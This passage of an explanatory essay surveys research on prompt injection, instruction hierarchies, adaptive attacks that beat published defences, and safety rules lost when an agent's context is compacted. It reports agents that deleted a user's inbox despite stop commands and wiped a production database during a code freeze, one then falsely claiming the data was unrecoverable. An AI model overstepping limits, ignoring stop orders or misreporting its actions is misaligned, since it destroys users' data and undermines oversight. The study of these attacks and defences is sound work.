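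Nothing in this calculation can block the French request the way a bounds register blocks a forbidden memory reference. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who wrote a passage from how it sounds rather than from its label.

### Training a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode. It proposed that system messages should take precedence over user messages, and user messages over tool outputs such as web search results. Wallace and colleagues tried to establish this order with training examples instead of hardware.

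A model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar. The training data therefore had to include both lower-priority instructions that fit with the higher-priority ones and lower-priority instructions that conflict with them.

For the first kind, the researchers had a model split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They placed the parts in messages with different roles, then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message. For the second kind, they added a conflicting instruction and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen it. Where no sensible answer was left, they trained it to refuse. They treated every instruction on a web page as illegitimate and acknowledged that this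 was a simplification.

They applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a version trained similarly but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved most, by 63%, against attempts to extract the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, that they had deliberately left out of the training data. Writing the hierarchy into the system message of a model without this training worked much less well.

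The training also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks and innocent questions about its system prompt. Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. Kernel mode protects against programs its designers never imagined, whereas a trained ranking of instructions covers new inputs only as far as the model generalises, and only testing can show how far that is.

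### Early tests with simple conflicts

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on conflicting instructions, using conflicts whose outcomes a short program could check. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible rules. In one pair, one rule required at least ten sentences and the other required fewer than five. The other pairs concerned language, capital letters, length in words, and whether or how often certain words should appear. Each rule in a pair had priority in turn, which made 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 conflicts. In the basic set-up, the system message contained the rule with priority, and the user's message contained the task and the competing rule.

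They divided the responses into three groups. R1, the primary obedience rate, is the share that satisfied only the rule with priority. R2 is the share that satisfied only the competing rule, and R3 is the share that satisfied neither. Because R3 includes incompetence, such as miscounting sentences, they also calculated R1/(R1 + R2), which measures how often the model followed the right rule when it followed exactly one.

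The two measures can differ greatly. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, mentioned the conflict in 20.3% of its responses. In those responses, R1 was 30.7%, R2 was 37.7% and R3 was 31.6%, so the ratio was 30.7/(30.7 + 37.7), or about 0.45. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, R1 was 47.9% and R2 was 0.7%, for a ratio of about 0.99. It failed to follow the system rule about half the time but almost never followed the user's rule instead. Geng and colleagues thought this probably came from the training that Wallace and colleagues had described.

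With only one rule, the models complied 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When rules conflicted, the average primary obedience rate ranged from 9.6% for a small Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini, which did better than the larger GPT-4o. Adding "you must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped some models, but the best result with simple instructions was only 63.8%.

The models also had biases unrelated to priority. All six, for example, tended to use lowercase rather than capitals, whichever rule was in the system message. Numbering the two rules and telling the model which to follow worked much better than relying on roles. This guidance raised Llama 3.1 70B from 14.2% to 75.8% when placed in the system message, and to 79.7% when placed in the user's message. That gives developers little assurance, since users can write such guidance too.

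These were single exchanges about formatting, where following the user does little harm, and not every developer had trained its models on the hierarchy. The same models might not have abandoned a safety rule as easily. Still, the low scores show that in 2024, putting an instruction in the system role did little by itself to make models follow it over the user's.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI now trains its models to rank instructions from four sources: system, developer, user and tool. A system message can contain OpenAI's safety policy, while a developer message contains the instructions of the company building the product. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it to help without giving away the answer. If the student asks for just the answer to an equation, the tutor should start explaining how to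 factor it.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries an answer and receives a score, seems well suited to teaching models which instructions take priority, but OpenAI found three problems with the obvious approach. A model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, and so learn nothing about priority. Conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and the second model that judges the answers makes mistakes. The model being trained may also learn that refusing everything earns a good score.

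The training set, IH-Challenge, deals with these problems by keeping the tasks very simple. A higher-priority message might tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", while a lower-priority message is written to make it do something else. A short program checks the answer, so no judge is needed. OpenAI designed the set so that no single trick, such as always refusing, would earn a high score on every task. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026, *IH-Challenge*) trained GPT-5 Mini on the set, generating new adversarial examples during training.

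Although the tasks were artificial, the improvement carried over to more realistic ones. The average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The trained model also responded better to safety rules in its system prompt without becoming less helpful overall. Some of the individual results from OpenAI are less flattering (higher is better in every row):

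| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (TensorTrust) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
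| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training made no difference to how the model handled conflicts between system and developer instructions, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain why. Ranking system instructions above developer instructions protects a provider's safety policy from its own business customers, who have more control over the input than ordinary users do.

The chat results also got worse. OpenAI lists them under the heading "No capability regressions", which is fair for science and mathematics, but people choosing between two chatbots might consider the lower chat results a regression. A provider that wants its model to follow system prompts more strictly may have to accept a slightly less appealing product.

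Guo and colleagues report that the model also reached the top of an internal test of prompt injection. That test was static, so it can't measure how well the model would resist attackers who keep trying and adapt.

### A wider comparison

OpenAI tested one small model. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the security company HiddenLayer, compared 32 configurations of models from several companies, counting the same model with different reasoning settings separately. Their paper, *IH-BENCHMARK*, uses 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 contain a conflict. In some of these, a user asks for something the system prompt prohibits. In the others, the user makes a harmless request and the conflicting instruction is in an email, web page or other material that a tool returns. The researchers ran each model through every scenario five times.

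Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over instructions from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Without a conflict, they passed 96.6% and 98.3% of the tests, respectively, so a general lack of ability explains few of the failures.

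A model can score well on one kind of conflict and worse on the other. Grok 4.20 with reasoning upheld the system prompt in 92.7% of cases but resisted instructions from tools in only 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% against tools and 93.1% against users. Developers building an agent that reads outside material should therefore check the score against tools separately, because the overall score can hide it.

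The kind of rule mattered too. On average, models resisted 80.3% of the injected instructions that tried to expose information, but only 49.8% of those that tried to change the form of the response, such as its language. That is better than the reverse. Less reassuringly, a system prompt banning all tools held only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one named tool. The harness could enforce a complete ban itself by not offering the model any tools.

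Firmer wording helped on average. Adding an instruction to disregard attempts to override the rule raised compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when user requests directly conflicted with the rule. A detailed warning about material from tools raised average compliance in conflicts with that material from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.20 with reasoning went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at about the same level and reached only 35.2%. A developer can't assume a prompt that works on one model will work on another, or presumably on the next version of the same model.

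Reasoning before answering also seems to help. GPT-5.4's overall compliance was 87.6% with reasoning off, ten points lower than at the medium setting. With reasoning, compliance rose from 85.0% to 94.3% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and from 62.4% to 76.9% for Grok 4.20.

The test has only one user request per scenario, and most of the prohibited acts are harmless, because McCauley and colleagues wanted to measure obedience to the hierarchy separately from general safety training. A model might be more careful about a dangerous request than about a forbidden word. But the attacks come from fixed templates, so a model with a perfect score could still fail against a new attack.

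### What happens inside the model

When a model follows the user instead of the system prompt, it may have failed to detect the conflict, or detected it and resolved it the wrong way. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of either failure in the models' internal calculations. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules about format, style and wording, and first tested eight open models on them.

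All eight models followed a single rule at least 94% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system rule from 10% to 96% of the time. To isolate the effect of the role, both rules were also tested in the user's message. Moving a rule to the system message made Gemma 4 31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it and Llama 3.1 8B 29 points less likely. The move had the intended effect on three models, the opposite effect on three, and almost no effect on two. One of those two was Gemma 3 27B, whose message format has no separate system role and adds the system text to the user's message.

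They then examined Llama 3.1 8B, the least obedient model. They recorded its internal state at the last token of the prompt, before it began its answer, and trained a simple classifier to predict which rule the model would follow. The classifier scored 97%, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that knew only which rules were involved and how the prompt presented them scored 80%. Some success was expected, since any model that sometimes follows one rule and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere, so the extra 17 points are more informative. Two other models gave similar results.

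Adding a particular vector to the model's internal state as it generated its answer raised compliance with the system rule from 13.2% to 53.0%, excluding garbled responses. But the vector that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 15.6%, so a signal that predicts the model's behaviour well may be almost useless for controlling it.

Zeng and colleagues had more success by enlarging the value vectors of the system rule and shrinking those of the conflicting request in the parts of the model where the request was dominating. On the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, this raised the primary obedience rate of three models from below 18% to as much as 92%. To use the method, someone has to identify which stretches of text conflict.

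Interventions of this kind have an advantage over a system prompt because they act on the calculation itself, so a user who can only send text can't remove them. Only whoever runs the model can apply them. But they only make obedience more likely, and the evidence for them is thin. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested theirs on one small model and four pairs of rules, and it had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements. They also don't know whether conflicts over safety work the same way as conflicts over lists and verb tenses.

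### What a safety prompt achieves in ordinary use

Most chatbot users aren't trying to defeat the system prompt, so a safety rule there may still prevent a lot of harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of how much. Anthropic tested the model through its programming interface (API) with no system prompt, and again with a near-final version of the prompt it uses on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The tests left out the other safeguards Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time monitoring.

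On single harmful requests in seven languages, the model gave a harmful response 3.66% of the time without the claude.ai system prompt and 1.46% with it. The model also refused more acceptable questions on sensitive subjects with the prompt, 0.47% compared with 0.09%. Per 10,000 requests of each kind, that is 220 fewer harmful responses and 38 more refusals of acceptable questions. This looks like a good trade, although acceptable questions are presumably far more common in practice.

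The differences were larger in long conversations. Another Claude model played a user whose personality, aim and tactics Anthropic's policy experts had described. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 69% of cases without the system prompt and 90% with it (both ±9 points). In child safety conversations, the figures were 86% and 99%. Without the prompt, the model too readily accepted innocent explanations for worrying requests, and Anthropic had added instructions to the claude.ai prompt to deal with this.

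Other recent Claude models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5 went from 58% to 96% on self-harm, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 61% to 85%. The system prompt probably contributed to these increases.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the system prompt. The API results for Opus 5 combine tests in which the model reasoned before answering, which Anthropic calls thinking, with tests in which it didn't. On claude.ai, Opus 5 always thinks. Thinking may therefore account for some of the improvement and some of the extra refusals. McCauley and colleagues measured something different, but the gains they found from reasoning make this a serious possibility. To measure the prompt's effect, Anthropic would have to keep thinking turned on and change only the prompt.

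Safety instructions in a system prompt can affect the model only if they are present. A claude.ai user can't delete Anthropic's instructions, but a developer using the API writes the system prompt and can leave them out. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards if their users may include children or people with bad intentions.

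## Defences inside the model under determined attack

A safety instruction that works well in ordinary use may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Attackers have an advantage because developers usually finish a defence before anyone attacks it, and an attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this advantage against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past all of them, in most cases with a success rate above 90%.

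### Twelve defences

Most of the teams behind these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of attacks from earlier papers or an automated attack that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used attacks adapted to each defence, with plenty of computing power.

Their automated attacks all run in a loop. A program proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. One version uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes would help. Another trains a second language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeed. A third searches by keeping the most successful texts and using a language model to vary them. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500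 people attacked the defences by hand.

Three of the defences consist only of text in the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. A standard set of fixed injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Both defences emphasise what the user asked for, which doesn't help much if the attacker presents the injected instruction as part of that task. The third defence, a safety prompt that a program had optimised against jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time.

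Trained defences did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Two other trained defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case. The attacks on trained models mostly worked by imitating system-level text, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion.

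Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Generating new attacks during training works better, at least against attacks of the same type. OpenAI did this with IH-Challenge, so the poor results of these older methods don't necessarily carry over to models trained on it.

Four of the remaining defences are separate detectors, and the best of them still let through 71% of attacks. The last two rely on the attacker not knowing something. One of these, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model makes the same tool calls again, the outside material must have prompted them. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this scheme and 95% with full knowledge of it. Like the secret cipher on DVDs, a defence of this kind loses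 much of its value once people know how it works.

People were better attackers than programs. On a subset of the tests, hundreds of participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. A single human attacker would do worse than the group.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether a defence could be broken, regardless of how hard it was. They don't count a defence as secure if a day's work on a cluster of rented processors can defeat it. This standard is similar to the one cryptographers use and much stricter than the one publishers apply to Denuvo, which they consider worth buying if it lasts three months. The researchers also tested each defence alone and used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

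### Better scores on fixed attacks

Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents with injected instructions. It worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several AI companies to turn the entries into a benchmark. The scenarios involve writing code, operating a computer through its screen and using other tools. In each, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment.

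In July 2026, Anthropic published results for 1,130 injection attacks across 28 scenarios, using attacks that had already worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against its successor, Opus 5. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%, almost the same as the earlier GPT-5.5 at 20.8%, so newer models don't always resist injection better. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without their extra safeguards, while its competitors' public services may have included some.

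By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rate was 9.2% for the best competitor, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

Opus 5 now scored 4.8%, more than double its July result. Newer attacks probably explain some of the increase. The set-up had also changed, because Anthropic now required outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

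Gray Swan's competitions target particular models, and attacks tailored to one model usually work better on it than on others. Anthropic therefore leaves out models that were targets in the recent competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means nobody designed the attacks specifically for the models in the results, whereas a determined attacker would tailor attacks to the model.

### What 15 attempts add up to

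A success rate of 0.2% per attempt sounds negligible, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

The measured rates are lower than this formula predicts:

| Model and benchmark version | One attempt | 15 attempts, predicted | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
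| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Some of these gaps are due to rounding. Fable 5.1's 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. Using 0.07% gives a prediction of 1.0%, which matches the measured rate. If the true rate for Opus 5 in July was 0.15%, the prediction falls to 2.2%. But rounding can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

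The likely explanation is that successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. If 14.5% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in six of the 28 scenarios and none succeeded in the other 22, the average would be 3.1% per attempt, as measured. With 15 attempts, the attacker would have about a 90% chance in each of the six weak scenarios and no chance in the others, for an overall rate of 19%. Most of the extra attempts would add nothing, because they would target scenarios that the attacker had already broken or ones where no attack on the list works. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but this simple version comes close to the measured 20.0%.

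Another of Anthropic's July tests shows how strong this concentration can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts overall, but all the successes were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the same number of successes would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios at least once.

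The 0.54% average is badly misleading for someone whose agent does that task. The benchmark also gives every scenario equal weight, whereas an attacker who can choose between targets will look for the weak one.

A fixed list can also understate the risk because its attacks aren't revised after each failure. The benchmark's 15 attempts come from attacks that people wrote earlier for other models. A real attacker can learn from each failure, so the chance of success may rise faster than the formula predicts. However, every attack on the list had already worked on several models, so the list is probably better than what a beginner would write.

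### A stronger attacker

Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that improve with practice. For coding agents, it uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains the attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new ones, making 200 attempts per scenario. In July, this attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, with both models reasoning before they acted. It succeeded at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 13 against Opus 5.

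Anthropic found a similar improvement for agents that use a web browser, where the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 3.70%. But a low rate on one set of attacks evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The rate for Claude Mythos 5 was 2.6% on the Gray Swan benchmark, close to Opus 5's, and 29.7% in the browser test.

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of the coding attacker for longer, on a more varied set of attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions in September, again with the models reasoning first:

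| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Newer attacker, attempts | Newer attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5 against the older attacker but slightly less safe against the newer one. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern, which now appears in some of the best-defended models available.

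These results are harder to compare because classifiers sent much of the coding work, which resembled hacking, to Opus 4.8. That model resists injection less well. In the test with the older attacker, it answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5, which probably explains much of the rise from 0.56% in July to 2.68%. The safeguard against hacking therefore made the agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic is working on the problem. Sonnet 5 gives the clearest comparison because it answered every request itself in the older attacker's test, and the newer attacker still raised its rate from 0.3% to 19.47%.

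Every success against Fable 5.1 came from a request that Opus 4.8 had answered, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those may have included the most effective attacks. The newer attacker did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves.

Adding a separate detector that inspects tool outputs cut the newer attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

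Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions. The test attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, while a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up the agent and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. These are good reasons not to read 90.93% as the chance that a real attack will succeed.

Anthropic sells the coding agent to anyone, so an attacker can practise on the same agent the victim uses until an attack works, then send the victim only that attack. Malware authors similarly test their programs against antivirus products before releasing them. The attacker would still have to guess the victim's files and instructions. Practising on a hosted model also leaves a record with the provider, which may notice the activity and close the account.

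### Can prompt injection be solved?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, so the NCSC advised developers to focus on limiting the damage a successful injection can do.

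OpenAI reached a similar conclusion the same month, when it described its work to protect its Atlas browser. It said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The NCSC's argument depends on how current models process text, so it isn't a proof like Cohen's theorem about virus detection. Someone may design a model that keeps instructions and data apart, but no results for current models contradict the argument. Training has made successful injections rarer, but it hasn't produced a rule that a model can't break.

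Others put more weight on the falling rates. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", quoted the post on his blog without comment (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's comparison with scams partly supports this view. Nobody has solved fraud, but banks keep it low enough to stay in business, and companies still employ people who sometimes fall for fake emails.

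The two positions are partly compatible, since a problem can be both unsolvable and manageable. They disagree about how much access a low attack success rate justifies. A 1% rate may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public web pages, where a successful injection produces a bad summary. The same rate is much harder to accept for an agent that can read a company's email and send messages to outsiders.

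Failure rates also mean something different when an attacker is involved. If a machine part fails at random 1% of the time, an engineer can add a spare and expect both to fail together about once in 10,000 times. An attacker looks for the cases in which the model fails and repeats them. Anthropic points out that if an attack works, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise every agent that summarises it. The "one break serves all" problem of DRM also applies here because thousands of customers use the same model, but it is less severe because their instructions and tools differ.

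The figures also depend on where the attack enters. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instruction hierarchy but only 97.13% of injections hidden in outside material. The failure rate was therefore nearly 300 times higher for outside material, which agents spend much of their time reading. OpenAI's test differs from Gray Swan's, so these results can't show whether GPT-6 Sol is better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

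### Repair speed and attackers' costs

AI companies can repair a hosted model much faster than the film industry could repair DVDs. An update reaches every customer at once, and the company has no old players to support. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so it has had a chance to train against new attacks every six to ten weeks. It can update a separate detector without waiting for a new model.

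However, release dates don't show how long a particular attack keeps working. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took months to fix. Cross notes that it let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the public learned of it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it. This case may not be typical, because the flaw involved the software around the model as well as the model itself.

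Attempts are cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt that uses 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would therefore cost 20 cents. At 200 attempts per scenario, each scenario would cost $40 and a full test of 40 scenarios would cost $1,600, or more if the tasks were longer.

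Producing attacks worth trying is the larger expense. Nasr and colleagues report that one well-known automated method needs 256,000 queries to optimise a text of 20 tokens. They found existing automated attacks slow, expensive and often worse than a skilled person. Gray Swan's newer automated attacker suggests that this is changing, at least for those who can afford to train one. Neither Gray Swan nor Anthropic has published the cost of that training with the results, so it is hard to say how many criminals could do the same.

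Defenders can also use such attackers before release. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had trained an automated attacker to look for injections that work on Atlas, and had used the results to train new versions of the model. This reduces the outsider's advantage of moving second, because the developer has already tried many of the attacks an outsider would think of. It works only to the extent that the developer's attacker is as good as the outsider's, and Sonnet 5's results show how much difference a better attacker can make.

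So far, repair seems to have helped most against people who copy known attacks. They may well be the majority of attackers, just as most game cheaters buy a cheat instead of writing one. The evidence that repair gives defenders an advantage over skilled attackers who target one product is much weaker. It would help to know how often injections succeed against real customers and how long each one keeps working, but AI companies publish far less about this than EA does about cheating in *Battlefield 6*. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, Willison's biggest complaint was that the company had given so little detail about how it was dealing with prompt injection.

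## Safety instructions in an agent's working memory

An agent can break a safety rule even when nobody is attacking it. If a user types "ask me before deleting anything" into a conversation, that sentence shares a limited space with every email and file the agent reads afterwards. When the space runs out, the harness makes room by shortening or discarding older text, which by then includes the rule.

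### What happens when the context window fills up

Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* lists what counts towards a model's context window: the system prompt, tool descriptions, any instruction files, and the full message history, including every tool call and its result. Once a request is too large, the model's provider rejects it and the session stalls.

Harnesses usually avoid this by compaction, replacing older parts of the conversation with something shorter. Some keep only the latest messages, but more often the harness asks a model to summarise the older ones. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, by default keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens unchanged and summarises what came before. The full transcript may still be on disk, but as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model.

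The summary is meant to let the agent continue its task, so it records the goal, the progress so far and the next step. "Don't delete anything until I say so" is none of these. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls such an instruction a side constraint, because removing it doesn't change the goal, only which ways of pursuing it are acceptable. An agent that has lost a side constraint therefore works as competently as before, and the user sees no error message.

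A rule can also fail while it is still in the context window. It may be diluted, losing influence as other text accumulates around it, or outranked, when something else in the context pushes the model more strongly towards the forbidden act.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had been testing an OpenClaw agent on a small practice inbox. According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks. Yue then gave the agent a real inbox and instructed it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told.

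The agent started deleting email. Willison reproduced Yue's posts and described the accompanying screenshot. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, and Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Fortune reported that it deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds" in a summary labelled as AI-generated. "Entire" may be an exaggeration, because a comment in one of the agent's commands described the target as everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

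Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This was a user's diagnosis, and Yue wasn't sure it was complete. Another user suggested that the agent's instruction files might have told it to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had deleted such lines beforehand but may have missed some.

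Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised more phrases as commands to stop. They included "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the messages Yue had typed, although the release notes don't mention the incident. The harness itself now checks for these phrases, and recognises one only if the message contains nothing else. This makes a runaway agent easier to stop but does not preserve the instruction that went missing.

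### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's coding agent and posted about it as he went. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

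When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent replied that it had seen empty query results and panicked, and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and restored it. The agent's wrong answer about recovery is a good reason to distrust its answer about panic too. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text, and the explanation isn't a record of what caused the action.

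Nobody has shown that compaction was involved. The agent could describe the freeze when asked, which suggests that the rule was still somewhere in its context but that the agent gave more weight to whatever made the command seem useful. Lemkin complained that users had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze was only a request and did not change the agent's access to the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a new version could no longer reach the live data. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

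### Compliance after compaction

Wang and colleagues re-created Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it, then sent a short message such as "continue" that didn't authorise any deletion.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did in 30 of them afterwards. The rule survived the summary in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that had lost the rule (37%). This makes Yue's diagnosis much more believable but doesn't prove it.

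The researchers also repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries. The agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. In one example from the paper, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional email and spam. Repeating the rule doesn't correct such a summary, so the model is left with conflicting instructions.

*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request to break it. No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction of the context, the models broke it 30% of the time on average, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, with only 27 trials per model.

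GLM-5.1's perfect score depended on which model wrote the summary. On the five tasks with company-specific rules, it broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% from DeepSeek's. In another test, Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. With the rule restored to the same summary, the rate was zero. A developer who chooses a model because it follows rules should also check which model writes the summaries.

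Compaction did far more damage to some rules than to others. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for acts that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The rules most at risk are the ones a model couldn't guess. The location of the rule mattered as well:

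| Where Chen put the rule | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The system message did well because the harness didn't compact it. A user who types a rule into a chat window usually can't exempt it from compaction.

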